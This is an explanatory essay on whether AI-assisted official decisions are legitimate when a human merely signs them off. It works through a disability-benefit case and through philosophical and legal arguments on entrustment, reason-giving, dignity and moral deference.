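# Does the legitimacy of an AI-assisted decision depend on human participation in forming it?

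## What is the difference between forming a decision and signing it off?

Public agencies, employers, lenders and courts use artificial intelligence (AI) to prepare decisions about people. An AI system gathers the evidence, ranks the options or drafts the reasons, and a named person then approves the result. People disagree about whether this approval makes the decision legitimate, meaning that the decision-maker is entitled to make this decision in this way. One view is that approval is enough, because somebody with authority has put their name to the outcome and will have to answer for it. The other view is that this person must also have taken part in forming the decision.

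When critics question an organisation's AI tools, it can respond that a person makes the final decision. An official from the US Department of Veterans Affairs told a congressional subcommittee that a trained employee decides every disability claim and that the tools only support that employee, as FedScoop reported in *VA's AI use to fix disability claims backlog sparks concerns from Congress*. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026) describes a similar argument by the insurer State Farm in a lawsuit that touched on its software for routing claims and flagging possible fraud. The company said that employees ultimately handled claims individually and at their own discretion. Both statements may be true, but they don't establish what the employee did before signing off on the decision.

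Suppose a woman with a relapsing joint disease claims a disability benefit. The scheme pays people who cannot walk 50 metres on more than half the days in an ordinary month. Her 140-page file contains the claim form, a diary of her symptoms, two years of notes from her family doctor and a letter from a hospital specialist. Before an officer opens the file, an AI system summarises it on one page, scores the claim at 31 out of 100 (the office treats anything under 50 as a likely refusal) and drafts a letter refusing the benefit. The officer must approve the letter before it goes out.

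The officer is the responsible person because he has the authority to grant or refuse the claim and must answer for the result. The claimant is the affected person.

### The stages of a decision

A good deal of work has to happen before that letter reaches her, and the officer need not do much of it.

Framing determines which question the claim raises. Under the rule, what matters is the number of days on which she is unable to walk 50 metres. Medical records more readily show whether she can walk 50 metres at all, and a system that scores claims from those records can end up assessing that instead, without anyone having decided to change the question.

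Selecting the evidence means deciding which of the 140 pages bear on that question. The applicant's counsel challenged this stage in *Mehrara*, a Canadian visa case that *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases* discusses, by asking whether an officer really decides on an application when the software presents a "truncated single row of evidence". Counsel could object to what the officer was shown without denying that he made the final choice.

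Forming a decision also involves working out the options. The office could award the benefit, refuse it, award it for a year and then review it, or ask the specialist for more detail. A drafted refusal gives the officer one of these and leaves the officer to think of the rest. Proposing an option and choosing it are separate tasks, and people who work with AI seem much more willing to hand over the proposing. In *Atria Dawn* (2026), a review of work that people did with AI help, humans made the final choice in 85.5% of decisions about methods or parameters. In 55.4% of all such decisions, the human chose something the AI had proposed, so nearly two in three human choices started from the AI's suggestion. These figures come from participants' own accounts of who did what, in work quite unlike a benefit claim, so they illustrate the split but don't measure it for public offices.

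Weighing means deciding how much each consideration should count, for example how much to rely on months of diary entries compared with a single clinic examination.

Framing, evidence, options and weighing make up the formation of the decision. Commitment comes next, when someone settles on a result and stops treating the matter as open. Sign-off, the last step, is approving a result that has already taken shape. In an office without AI, the officer would settle on refusal and then write the letter. When AI has already drafted the letter, the refusal can exist in writing before anyone has settled on it, and the draft may become final without anyone ever doing so.

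Now picture four officers, each handling this same file.

The assess-first officer reads the file, works out what the rule requires and writes a two-paragraph provisional view before he opens the AI's summary, score and letter. Where they differ from his view, he goes back to the file.

The file-checking officer sees the output first and then compares it with the file, including the specialist's letter and the diary. If the file doesn't support the draft, he rewrites it or throws it out.

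The officer who reads the summary thinks hard, but only about one page. He compares the summary with the score and the letter, finds that they agree, and approves.

The clicking officer has sixty letters in his queue. He approves this one and opens the next.

| Stage | Assess-first | File-checking | Summary-reading | Clicking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing | Officer | System, open to the officer's revision | System | System |
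| Evidence | Officer | System, then officer | System | System |
| Options | Officer | System, then officer | System | System |
| Weighing | Officer | Officer, starting from the system's answer | Officer, on the system's summary | System |
| Commitment | Officer | Officer | Officer | Nobody, clearly |
| Sign-off | Officer | Officer | Officer | Officer |

The bottom row is the same in every column, and the office's records may also look the same, with a name, a date and an approval. Only the clicking officer is rubber-stamping, meaning that he signs off without making any assessment of his own. The summary-reading officer is the harder case because he is conscientious and does assess something. But he learns very little from finding that the summary, the score and the letter agree, since they all came from the system whose answer he wants to check.

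Writers in other fields make much the same distinction. Tan (2026), in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, classifies the steps of safety-critical design work by how AI takes part in them, and distinguishes two arrangements that both involve human judgment. In one, an authorised engineer produces the deliverable and the AI only advises. In the other, the AI produces it and the engineer decides whether to accept it. Tan adds that a recorded acceptance gives the result authority but does not make it correct. *Who Does What in AI Auditing* (2026), a study of people who audit AI systems using AI agents, contrasts an agent that suggests possibilities for a person to develop with an agent whose finished output already contains the reasoning. On its account, meaningful involvement depends on how the person and the agent divide the work of judging, and having the final say does not guarantee it.

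### Legitimacy, and whose participation is at issue

Legitimacy is an entitlement, and people easily mistake it for other good qualities of a decision. In *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, Stone and Mittelstadt (2024) complain that writers on automated decisions do this constantly. The refusal letter shows how legitimacy differs from those other qualities.

Accuracy concerns whether the claimant falls outside the rule, and a refusal can be accurate even if nobody entitled to refuse her considered the claim. Fairness concerns how the office treats her and how it spreads benefits and errors across claimants, and an office could treat everyone evenly while exercising a power it should not have. Acceptance concerns what she and the public believe about the decision, and she may accept the letter only because she does not know how the decision was made. Legal liability concerns whom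 a court would hold responsible for harm, which varies with the jurisdiction and the statute.

Perceived legitimacy, which researchers often measure, is the degree to which people regard a decision or decision-maker as entitled to acceptance. A survey can establish that the public trusts an office whose officers only click to approve, but more survey data would not establish whether the office deserves that trust.

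"Participation" also has two meanings. The claimant participates when she fills in the form, keeps the diary or talks to somebody at the office. Her voice in the decision is her opportunity to put her case to whoever decides. The officer participates when he helps form the decision. Each can happen without the other. The office could interview her for an hour, have the system transcribe and score the interview, and leave the officer only to click to sign off the result. Or an officer could spend two days on her file and never contact her. The dispute over signatures is about the officer's part, and giving the claimant more voice does not make up for his lack of participation if no one with authority listens.

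A workable definition of meaningful participation is an informed contribution to forming a decision, made with authority, that could have changed the result. Each condition is needed. An intern who reads the whole file has information but no authority. An officer whose corrections the software discards has both but cannot change the result. The officer who clicked had authority and could have withheld the click, but he knew nothing about the claim and contributed nothing to forming the decision.

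### Gates and switches

Asking whether a decision could have happened without a person is not a reliable test of whether that person took part in it. Baum and Laux (2026) show why in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, where their causal analysis is more careful than most.

Baum and Laux object that people use "human in the loop" both for an annotator who labels training examples and for a manager who could in theory override a hiring recommendation, though the two affect outcomes in quite different ways. They propose looking instead at how a person causally affects the outcome. Applying their idea means asking what would happen if the person did nothing.

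A person works as a gate when the process cannot produce a decision without their contribution. Baum and Laux reserve the term "human in the loop" for this role, which they describe as constitutive. The person has a corrective role, as a switch or "on the loop", when the process would finish without them and they can only step in to stop, change or override it.

The benefit office has a gate, because no letter goes out until an officer approves it. If one setting is changed so that refusals go out automatically after ten days unless an officer objects, the office has a switch, though the officer's screen might look the same. These arrangements match levels 5 and 6 of a well-known scale of automation. At level 5 the computer acts if the human approves, and at level 6 it acts unless the human vetoes the action within a limited time. Baum and Laux argue that a scale of increasing machine authority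 hides how the person's role changes in kind between these two levels.

Switches differ in when a person can use them. An officer who watches the ten-day queue can still save this claimant's benefit, whereas a team leader who reads fifty posted letters every Friday can only get the system adjusted for later claimants. A manager can also set limits in advance, such as forbidding the system to draft a refusal when a specialist's letter is less than three months old, and revise them with experience. Baum and Laux count all three as corrective roles, but only the first allows a person to change an individual decision before it takes effect.

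So far the gate looks like the stronger position. Baum and Laux also consider a person who watches a process and lets it run. If the output can't take effect without that person's endorsement, they say, the person is a gate, "however routine" the endorsement. If it can, the watching makes no causal difference to this output, but it may still matter because the person would have objected to a defective one.

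This makes all four officers gates, including the clicking officer. None of the sixty letters in his queue would have gone out if he had not clicked, so he is as necessary to each refusal as the assess-first officer is to his. Causal necessity therefore cannot be what makes participation meaningful, since a person can be necessary to a decision while knowing nothing about it.

It does not look indispensable either. Suppose an officer in the ten-day office reads the complete file on day six, weighs it, concludes that refusal is right and leaves the letter alone. The letter would have gone out without her. It is debatable whether she helped to *form* the decision or only confirmed it, but she was informed, had authority and could have changed the result, so her role was much more substantial than the clicking officer's. Baum and Laux similarly conclude that a person who must click "approve"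 every time, and does so without real judgment, is not providing oversight, and that a well-prepared person at a switch may do better. They draw implications from this for the tests of human involvement in European law.

Some of the causal idea can be saved by applying it to each stage of a decision separately. Baum and Laux point out that the label depends on which process one is describing. The driver of a partly automated car may be a gate for lane changes, a switch for the choice of route and neither, in the moment, for emergency braking. Similarly, in the benefit decision, the clicking officer is a gate for sending the letter but has no causal role in selecting the evidence. The causal question is therefore informative when asked about each stage, but when asked about the whole decision it has the same answer for everyone who signs.

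### Judging with the system or through it

Baum and Laux add a second dimension to causal position, because two people in the same causal role may differ in whether they form their judgment independently of the system or through it.

Baum and Laux distinguish complementary intelligence from hybrid intelligence. In complementary intelligence, human and machine each keep their own view and somebody combines the two. For example, a judge gets a risk score for a defendant and weighs it alongside the law, the facts of the case and her own impressions. In hybrid intelligence, the human's judgment partly consists of what the machine supplies, as when a surgeon operates with an augmented-reality display that marks tissue boundaries and risk zones in the field of view. The surgeon sees things that would otherwise be invisible and thinks with them. The test that separates the two kinds is whether the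 person could, in principle, have formed the same judgment by independent means.

The two dimensions are independent, so gates and switches both come in complementary and hybrid forms. The most instructive combination is illustrated by a clinician who supervises an early-warning system in intensive care. She can override it, but after long use her sense of what a dangerous patient looks like has come to follow the system's predictions. Even when she disagrees with an alert, she judges it by standards she learned from the system. Baum and Laux call this precarious, because effective oversight needs judgment that is at least partly independent of the system being assessed. An officer who has seen a score on every file for two years may be in the same position without knowing it.

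This second dimension helps with the benefit case but leaves a puzzle. The assess-first officer clearly has his own judgment. The summary-reading officer gets all his information about the claimant from the system, but he *could* have read the 140 pages. If "in principle" is read broadly enough, he passes the test for independent judgment without having read them. Baum and Laux allow that the distinction comes in degrees, which makes the problem less serious. But their test is about what a person is able to think without the machine, and what the officer actually did seems to matter more for the legitimacy of this refusal.

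A human can still help form a hybrid decision. The surgeon exercises her judgment through the system from start to finish, so she does more than sign off on its output.

### Counting the real questions

Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, approach the same subject through computability theory, the study of what machines can and cannot compute. They use the concept of an oracle machine, a program that runs by itself except at certain points, where it puts a question to an outside source, the oracle, and continues with whatever answer it gets. In their model, the oracle is a person. If *T* is the program and *f* is the person's answers, the whole system is *T* supplied with *f*.

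On this account, a question put to a person is a real query if different answers lead to different sets of possible results. If every answer leads to the same set, the machine may have consulted the person, but it has not used their answer. The person's power to halt everything does not make a question a real query.

That gives three set-ups. In trivial monitoring the program asks no real queries, so the result is the same whatever *f* is, unless the person stops the process. In endpoint action the program does its work, asks one real query and outputs the answer. In involved interaction it asks more than one real query, with no limit fixed beforehand, and computes in between, so that an early answer can shape which questions come later. (The last two correspond to what mathematicians call many-one and Turing reductions.)

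Chiodo and colleagues illustrate this with a route planner. It can offer the driver one route to accept or reject, or several to choose from. Or she can type that she wants to visit her sibling, and the planner asks when she is travelling, what she needs to bring and who is coming, and might then suggest a train on a different day. A benefit system could work in the same three ways. It could present a refusal, which the officer either approves or leaves in the queue. It could let him choose between a refusal, an award and a letter to the specialist. Or, early in the process, it could ask him which months to assess, then whether he finds the diary credible, and recompute after each reply.

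On this account a bare "approve" button with no alternative is trivial monitoring, while for Baum and Laux it is a gate. The two accounts are compatible, since Baum and Laux's concerns whether an output needs the person and the first concerns whether the person's answer affects which output results. The first comes closer to one element of meaningful participation, that the contribution could have changed the result. It also makes a lot depend on what happens to a letter that the officer declines to approve. If the letter sits in the queue, he can only delay the result. If it goes to a colleague who starts afresh, his refusal may change what the claimant gets.

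But the scheme classifies set-ups by what the machine asks, not by what the person knows when answering. If all four officers have a screen with "refuse", "award" and "write to specialist", all four are engaged in endpoint action, including the one who presses the top button sixty times. Chiodo and colleagues concede that the set-ups are hard to tell apart in practice. A system can ask pointless questions, or ask good ones and ignore the replies. A fixed list of questions can also be weaker than it looks, because in theory a single choice at the end could replace it. Twenty yes-or-no questions are equivalent to one menu with 2²⁰, or about a million, entries. People cope far better with the twenty questions, but that is because of human limits rather than a difference in the computation.

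They still favour involved interaction, because each real query shows the person part of the machine's working and gives them a chance to correct it. The argument is theoretical, and they acknowledge that the more often person and machine hand the work back and forth, the harder it becomes to say afterwards whose contribution produced the result. An officer who answered fourteen questions has influenced the refusal more than the officer who only clicked, but may find it harder to say which of his answers was decisive.

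### How a caveat gets lost

The officers differ, then, largely in what each can see of the grounds for the refusal. Hill (2026) offers a vocabulary for this in *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments*. He writes about company executives but allows that the same questions can apply to other roles that hold authority.

In his letter on page 87 of the file, the specialist writes that the claimant walked 200 metres in the clinic corridor. He adds that he saw her on a good day, that she reports managing no more than 20 metres on four days in seven, and that her scans fit this account. If her account is true, she qualifies, because four days in seven is more than half.

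The AI system first extracts the medical findings from the letter. Its note keeps most of the detail, recording that the claimant walks 200 metres, was examined on a good day and reports worse days. The one-page summary has less room, so it says only "able to walk 200 m; symptoms variable". The scoring model takes walking distance as a number, 200. The draft letter to the claimant tells her that, according to the medical evidence, she can walk 200 metres.

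No step contains a glaring mistake. "Symptoms variable" is a fair summary if only two words are allowed, and the number matches the one the specialist recorded. Yet the letter is based on a finding whose author had, in effect, warned against using it this way.

Hill calls this qualification attrition, meaning the loss or weakening of assumptions, uncertainties, dissent or conditions that matter to whether a decision is justified, as material passes from one stage to the next. In his business example, an analyst finds with moderate confidence that option A does best if demand stays above a certain level and a certain supplier remains available. By the time this reaches the board, it has become the statement that option A is optimal.

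Attrition is different from shortening, because a ten-page summary can drop a decisive caveat that a ten-word summary keeps ("walked 200 m, but examined on a good day"). Hill also distinguishes attrition from the familiar worry that AI systems are black boxes. The benefit office could buy a scoring model that shows exactly how it weighted every input to reach 31, and the officer still wouldn't know what was on page 87, because the caveat was lost before the scoring began.

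Hill calls the result of attrition the formation–authorisation gap, the difference between the grounds that a justified decision needs and those that remain accessible, intelligible and challengeable to whoever authorises it. Page 87 is accessible to the summary-reading officer in the sense that it is two clicks away. The phrase "symptoms variable" is intelligible to him as English, but he cannot tell from it that the whole claim depends on it. With four minutes per file and no way of writing to the specialist, he could do little to follow up the caveat even if he spotted it. The gap is wide for him and narrow for the assess-first officer, who has read the letter. The file-checking officer closes it if he happens to open the right document.

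The gap also affects answerability, which means being both able and obliged to give the reasons for a decision and respond to challenges. Suppose the claimant calls to ask why her bad days did not count. The officer who read only the summary is obliged to explain but isn't able to. He can only repeat the letter or go and read the file for the first time.

Hill doesn't blame AI for all of this, since a clerk who prepares a digest for a busy superior can also lose a caveat. He thinks AI changes how many intermediate versions there are, how quickly they are produced, and how finished they look. He also doesn't demand that the person in authority inspect everything. A decision may have many contributors and still leave only a small gap if the caveats that matter survive. For routine decisions, the real exercise of authority may have come earlier, when somebody approved the thresholds. In the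 benefit office, whoever decided that a score under 50 means a likely refusal would have exercised that authority.

Hill's paper is conceptual and reports no data. He derives predictions from his definitions but has not tested them. One is that narrowing the gap, while leaving the approver real power to intervene, will do more for accountability than adding another nominal approval. He accepts that if the gap explains nothing beyond the ordinary quality of a decision process, his theory only restates what others have found. The gap also concerns justification, so a wide one means that the officer lacks good grounds for the refusal. Showing that the office was not entitled to refuse takes a further argument.

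Official letters do sometimes leave out things of this kind. FedScoop reports that the inspector general of the US Department of Veterans Affairs found about 8,000 automated decisions or letters in the pension service that omitted findings favourable to the claimant and summarised the evidence incompletely. The report does not establish at what stage the findings were lost, or how many outcomes would have been different if they had been included.

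## Why might legitimacy depend on taking part in forming the decision?

Anyone who thinks the officer had to help form the decision needs to explain how the office's right to decide depends on what he did or failed to do. Stone and Mittelstadt don't argue for that connection, but their account of legitimacy helps clarify what it would have to be.

### Who may decide

Following the philosopher Seth Lazar, Stone and Mittelstadt ask who holds a power, how that person uses it and what for. Legitimacy concerns who holds the power, and explains why Magistrate Smith may set someone's bail conditions and Joe may not. Fairness, accuracy and efficiency concern how the power is used, and Stone and Mittelstadt argue that even together they can't entitle anyone to hold it. Their example is a person with an excellent investment record whose friend spends on impulse. The investor cares about the friend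 and would manage the friend's money fairly and well, but has no right to manage it. There can also be good reason to let a government without legitimate authority use a particular power, as when South Africa's apartheid government enforced the law against murder.

Public acceptance does not settle the "who" question either. Stone and Mittelstadt think it is an especially poor guide to the legitimacy of automated systems, because people stop questioning what they use every day, the systems look objective, and firms keep their workings secret. One work they criticise is a textbook by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan. Its chapter *When is automated decision making legitimate?* begins with whether an organisation should deploy a system at all, but later explains that institutions need people to believe in them.

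Legitimacy might depend on participation if the officer's power was granted on the condition that they use their own judgment. Stone and Mittelstadt allow that whoever grants a power can require the holder to use it in a certain way, and that a holder who ignores the requirement acts outside the power, or *ultra vires*. Without such a requirement, participation seems to be another "how" question, and an officer who reads the whole file makes a better decision without being any more entitled to make it.

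### Where an entitlement could come from

Stone and Mittelstadt test three traditional theories of what entitles the state to rule, to see whether they work for automated decision systems.

Consent would make the office's power an extension of the claimant's own freedom, because she would have chosen to submit to it. To consent, she must know what she is agreeing to and have a reasonable alternative. People often don't know that a system is in use, and many could not understand how it works even with a good explanation. A defendant cannot choose a court that doesn't use a risk-assessment tool, and the only school without an admissions algorithm may be too far away. Poorer people have fewer alternatives, so if legitimacy rests on consent, illegitimate power falls mostly on them. Stone and Mittelstadt conclude that consent can, at best, legitimize only low-stakes systems.

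Stone and Mittelstadt take the idea of public reason from John Rawls. It requires those in power to justify society's basic terms on grounds that no reasonable person would reject, such as equality in basic rights. Rawls meant it for constitutional fundamentals, and the choices behind an algorithm are much more particular. Somebody who builds a tool for predicting reoffending must decide how many harmless people a court may detain to avoid releasing a dangerous one. Reasonable people will disagree about that even after looking at the same facts about prison, jobs and public safety. Stone and Mittelstadt accept that public reason can still apply to systems so influential that they belong to the basic structure of society, and within groups whose members share enough values to agree.

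They are more hopeful about democratic authorisation, even though they say in their abstract that the prevailing philosophical understanding of legitimacy is ill-suited to automated systems. Democracy is attractive here because if everyone has equal influence over the rules, nobody is simply subject to somebody else's power. Citizens would not have to vote on technical details. Legislatures already authorise insurers to set premiums within legal limits, and they could authorise automated systems in the same way. Real democracies fall short of equal influence, so the legitimacy they confer is partial.

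None of this depends on what the officer does with the file. Democratic authorisation could even make him unnecessary, if a statute let the system refuse claims alone. Stone and Mittelstadt also assume that existing legitimate powers need no fresh justification, and an office that refuses benefits under a statute would normally have such a power. They are concerned with new relations of power, such as the one created when American courts adopted COMPAS, a commercial risk score for defendants, and its maker Northpointe gained an influence over detention that the state had previously held. The firm that built the benefit office's scoring model may have gained influence over refusals in the same way. An officer who works through the file keeps that influence in check, while one who only clicks lets it reach the claimant unchecked. There are four arguments for making the officer's work on the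 file a condition of legitimacy.

### Entrustment

Imagine that a university appoints an examiner to mark its final essays. She sends them to her cousin, an excellent scholar, and signs the mark sheet when it comes back. Every mark may be right, but the students can still complain that their examiner never examined them. The argument from entrustment applies the same thought to public office:

1. An authority gives the power to decide to the holder of an office so that he will use his own judgment on each case.
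2. He exercises a power given on those terms only if he makes that judgment.
3. An officer who signs off a result formed elsewhere does not make it.
4. He has therefore not exercised the power, and the claimant has a refusal that nobody entitled to refuse her has made.

Several legal writers come close to this view. American law forbids federal agencies to outsource "inherently governmental functions", which are so closely tied to the public interest that government employees must perform them. Rookard, in *Inherently Human Functions*, proposes a similar category of functions that agencies should not hand to algorithms, but concedes that agencies have struggled for decades to comply with the existing rule. Avery (2026), in *Introducing the "Hard" Problem of Artificial Legal Intelligence*, asks whether law that AI wrote or substantially shaped would keep the legitimacy of human law even if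 the system copied human legal reasoning perfectly. Avery calls this problem "hard" because it is unclear what would solve it, whereas one can at least imagine solutions to problems of transparency or accuracy.

The parties to a construction dispute are often businesses that can agree in advance to let an autonomous AI system settle it, so their consent is about as strong as consent gets. Yet Meliniotis (2026) argues in *The Algorithm and the Tribunal* that adjudication is "a human practice of responsible judgment", and that the main question is whether an algorithm could ever meet the conditions that justify the state in enforcing the result.

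The premise about what the authority wanted is the weakest. The authority may have wanted this officer's judgment, or it may have wanted correct answers by any reliable method and named an officer because no other method existed at the time. Part of the disagreement comes from different views of what the state is for. Volokh (2026) contrasts a Lockean view, on which the state is merely an instrument for protecting a liberty that exists without it, with a Kantian view, on which liberty cannot be protected without the state. A Lockean has no reason in principle to keep an inferior instrument, which could include an officer. A Kantian has more reason to care that a public institution acts, but this doesn't show that a particular person within it must do the judging.

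So the argument is much more convincing for some roles than for others. We appoint jurors and examiners largely for their personal judgment, but whoever wrote a benefit rule about walking 50 metres may have wanted to leave officers as little to judge as possible. Even where entrustment applies, it doesn't require the officer to do everything himself. The file-checking officer starts from the system's draft but still judges the claim, and it is hard to see what more the legislature could have asked of him.

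### Reasons

A claimant who has lost her benefit may still want to know why, and the argument from reasons treats this as something the office owes her:

1. An office that refuses someone owes her the reasons that produced the refusal.
2. An officer who merely approved a finished result does not have those reasons and can offer only reasons that he found afterwards.
3. An office is not entitled to impose a decision if nobody in it can give the reasons it owes.
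4. So an office whose officers merely approve finished results is not entitled to impose them.

An officer who first opens the file when the claimant telephones may still find enough in it to make a respectable case for refusal, but he is then arguing for a decision that has already been made. The drafted letter may not show why the claim was refused either, since a language model can write fluently about walking distance whether or not walking distance brought the score down to 31. *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (Pasquale, 2025) addresses official reasons in this situation, where chatbots can simulate reasoning. An office could send out thousands of well-written explanations that nobody there had ever held as reasons.

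As *Record Sufficiency* (2026) recounts, the US Supreme Court restated in 2020 that judges review an agency's action on the grounds the agency gave when it acted. The agency may later elaborate on its original reason but may not supply a new one, partly because litigants would otherwise have to contest reasons that keep changing. But the rule concerns only the agency's stated grounds and when it gave them. If the drafted letter goes out with the refusal, its reasons are given in time, even if the officer who signed it never thought about them.

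The Dutch childcare benefits affair shows that human review can fail when reviewers don't know the reasons behind what they are reviewing. Cofone recounts in *Public Institutions Can't Outsource Their Reasoning* that tax officials in the Netherlands relied on a self-learning system during most of the 2010s to pick out claims for a means-tested childcare subsidy that might be fraudulent. The system gave higher risk scores to families with certain characteristics, including dual nationality. Civil servants reviewed the flagged claims but had no information about why a family had received its score. The affair left more than 26,000 families wrongly accused.

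A civil servant in that position could search a family's paperwork for problems, but any he found would be a reason discovered after the family was already under suspicion. He could not have told the family what had caused the suspicion, and he could not easily have noticed that nationality was playing a part. Cofone argues that courts and agencies that use AI must still defend the reasoning behind their decisions, although AI sometimes makes this harder.

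The affair does not cleanly support the argument, because the accusations were false and the scoring treated families differently by nationality. The families therefore had decisive complaints whatever the reviewers knew. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) also criticises the Dutch authorities for failing to assess the effects on human rights, poor oversight and a lack of effective remedies. Testing whether the missing reasons matter on their own would require a system that was accurate and fair but whose grounds no reviewer could see. People's intuitions about such a case are probably less firm.

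The argument's vulnerable premise is that the office owes the reasons that *produced* the refusal. Critics reply that good reasons are enough, whatever their origin. Legal practice also supports the premise only unevenly. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (2021) says that administrative law contains no general duty to give reasons, though *Record Sufficiency* points out that European Union law does impose one.

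The argument also applies to fewer people than it may seem to. In *When No One Owns the Judgment*, Ye (2026) thinks that when academics use AI to review papers, a criticism written by AI can be acceptable if the reviewer has assessed it independently, agrees with it and could defend it from their own understanding of the paper. An officer who does the equivalent before signing a refusal has the reasons when it takes effect, even though the system found them first.

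### Dignity

Susienka (2026), in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, imagines that the technical problems have gone away. The system is unbiased, and human experts agree with every decision it makes. She thinks that in some high-stakes cases it would still be wrong to let it decide. Her argument, in outline, is this:

1. Everyone is entitled to recognition respect, which is the respect a person deserves simply for being a human moral agent.
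2. Where someone's life, liberty or similarly basic interests are at stake, recognition respect requires a moral agent to "bear the moral weight" of the decision.
3. An AI system is not a moral agent of the kind that can do so.
4. Leaving the decision to an AI system therefore wrongs the person, even if the decision is correct.

Bearing the moral weight means taking responsibility for applying a judgment to a particular person, aware of what it will mean for her life. Susienka takes the idea of recognition respect from the philosopher Stephen Darwall. Her main examples are judges and doctors, who have duties to the particular people in front of them. If a judge passes on a system's sentence without taking responsibility for it, she is only reporting a result, and no one has judged the defendant. Susienka adds that the defendant deserves a judgment about his own case, which statistical predictions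 don't provide because they describe people who resemble him in certain respects.

Susienka also thinks that people who hand over these decisions harm themselves. A judge who regularly has to apply a harsh law to actual defendants has repeated occasions to ask whether the law should be so harsh. She connects this with John Dewey's view that a democracy weakens when its citizens no longer feel effectively responsible for it.

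Some of Susienka's text suggests that a judge must make the decision but need not help form it. She writes that respect requires a human agent to take responsibility for "endorsing this judgment for this person", and a judge could endorse a sentence that a system had worked out in full. Yet she doubts that it is enough for people to check the output, override it if necessary and sign the paperwork, partly because overseers come under pressure to agree with the system, and partly because the system puts distance between the decision-maker and the person affected.

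On the most plausible reading of the argument, a human must do more than sign the decision but need not carry out every step of forming it. The clicking officer fails, because nobody can be aware of what a refusal means for a particular woman while knowing nothing about her. The summary-reading officer knows that her symptoms are "variable", but that tells him very little about her life. The file-checking officer can pass, even though he read the system's conclusion before he read about her. Contact with the evidence about the person seems essential. The argument gives no particular reason why a human should draw up the options or write the first draft.

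The premise that recognition respect takes this form needs the most defence. A fair and careful institution might express respect through its rules, its accuracy and its willingness to correct mistakes. Susienka replies that equal treatment by a machine would still leave the defendant unrecognised by the judge. But she accepts that people who have suffered from biased courts may prefer an AI judge, and she wouldn't prevent them from having one. If they can reasonably feel better respected by a machine than by a hostile official, then respect doesn't always require a human to be present.

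Susienka's conclusion that the person suffers an injustice also leaves legitimacy unsettled, because a decision-maker can be entitled to decide and still commit an injustice. The argument would need a further premise, that nobody is entitled to take away a person's liberty in a way that denies her recognition respect. Many people would accept that premise for prison sentences. Fewer would accept a similar one for disability benefits, although losing a benefit can be a disaster for the claimant, and Susienka leaves the boundary to public deliberation.

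### Moral understanding

A bail tool may estimate a 24% chance that a defendant will reoffend. A judge can reasonably rely on that forecast even if she could not have made it herself. But whether a 24% chance justifies jailing him before trial is a moral question. If the tool displays only "detain", she may defer to it on the moral question as well as the forecast, without noticing.

Philosophers have argued for years about whether there is anything wrong with relying on moral testimony, which means believing a moral claim on somebody else's word. Alison Hills, in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), describes a woman who comes to believe that eating meat is wrong because a trustworthy friend tells her so. Hills allows that the woman might *know* it is wrong, but the woman lacks moral understanding. She doesn't grasp why it is wrong in a way that would let her explain it in her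 own words and judge cases where the facts are slightly different.

Hills thinks that this matters for action as well as belief. An action has moral worth if the agent does the right thing for the reasons that make it right. The woman who gives up meat on her friend's word does the right thing, if her friend is correct, but the suffering of animals is not what moves her. Similarly, the judge who detains because the tool displays "detain" could not say why 24% is enough or whether 15% would have been. Applied to official decisions, the argument runs:

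1. A decision about someone's liberty or support often includes a moral question.
2. A person who answers it by deferring may know the answer without understanding it.
3. Without that understanding, she cannot act for the reasons that make the decision right.
4. An official is entitled to decide such a question only if she can act for those reasons.
5. An official who defers on the moral question is therefore not entitled to decide it.

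Hills's critics doubt that deference is such a failing. Paulina Sliwa observes in *In Defense of Moral Testimony* (2012) that people sensibly ask one another for moral advice when a situation is difficult or when they don't trust themselves to be impartial. When taking somebody's word looks bad, she thinks the fault usually lies elsewhere, for instance in the agent's ignorance of something so obvious. David Enoch argues in *A Defense of Moral Deference* (2014) that if an agent insists on her own view despite knowing that somebody else is more reliable on the question, she accepts a greater risk of wronging other people. This objection is especially strong against officials, because if a judge gets it wrong, someone else goes to prison.

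An AI system may also be unable to give moral testimony at all. Susienka cites Purves, Jenkins and Strawser, who argue that moral judgment takes capacities such as moral imagination, which machines cannot have. If they are right, the judge is worse off than the woman in Hills's example, whose friend presumably did understand. But Hills objects to deference, and people also use advice to improve their own understanding. A tool that laid out the reasons for and against detention might help the judge see something she had missed, and if she then made up her own mind, she would not have deferred.

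The premise linking entitlement to acting for the right reasons is clearly the weakest. A judge who gives the right sentence because she wants to finish early deserves no credit for it, but the court still had the right to impose it. Moral worth belongs to agents and their actions, and legitimacy is usually thought to require less. The argument does give a strong reason to want judges who understand what they are doing. Even that reason has limited force in the benefit case, because on how many days a woman can walk 50 metres is mostly a question of fact.

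### When little is left to choose

A defender of sign-off might accept some of this and reply that the human still makes the final decision. How much that matters depends on what the earlier work has left for the human to decide.

The dispute is especially sharp over weapons. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026) examines AI agents in military targeting, where the "kill chain" is the series of steps from gathering information to a strike. It holds that displacing a human, both morally and in what they know, means making their judgment insignificant to the outcome. On this view, AI agents can displace a commander even if she is present and presses the button. The paper considers the objection that work such as combining sensor data happens much earlier in the chain, and that a person who receives the relevant evidence and makes the final decision provides all the human judgment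 that matters.

*Transparency as Answerability* (2026) gives a hiring example that helps to assess that objection. An AI ranks all the candidates, those above a threshold go on to interview, and a hiring manager chooses from a small shortlist. The manager exercises genuine judgment, but only over candidates above the threshold. If 400 people apply and 20 get through, the manager may choose wisely among the 20, but no human has considered the rejections of the other 380.

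The manager's judgment decides which of the 20 gets the job, but it had no significance for the other 380. Whether upstream work makes the final choice insignificant therefore depends on whose case is being considered. In targeting, a commander who carefully reviews a list of proposed targets may protect the people on it from some mistakes. But she cannot consider an explanation of the sensor data that the agents discarded before they made the list, and that explanation might have shown that a building was a school.

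Defenders can also point to the people who designed and tested the system, a reply the targeting paper considers. Those people did exercise judgment, but they judged types of case, months or years before this one arose. They also often work for a contractor. If the legitimacy of a strike or a refusal depends on their judgment, Stone and Mittelstadt's worry about Northpointe applies here too, since nobody authorised the contractor to decide.

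### Blame without control

The person who signs a decision is also the one others will blame for it. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish compares this person to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the passengers. The human operator takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it, and this protects the technology's reputation. One of her cases is the loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009. The autopilot disconnected over the Atlantic, and the pilots suddenly had to take over an aircraft that automation had mostly been flying. They later received much of the blame.

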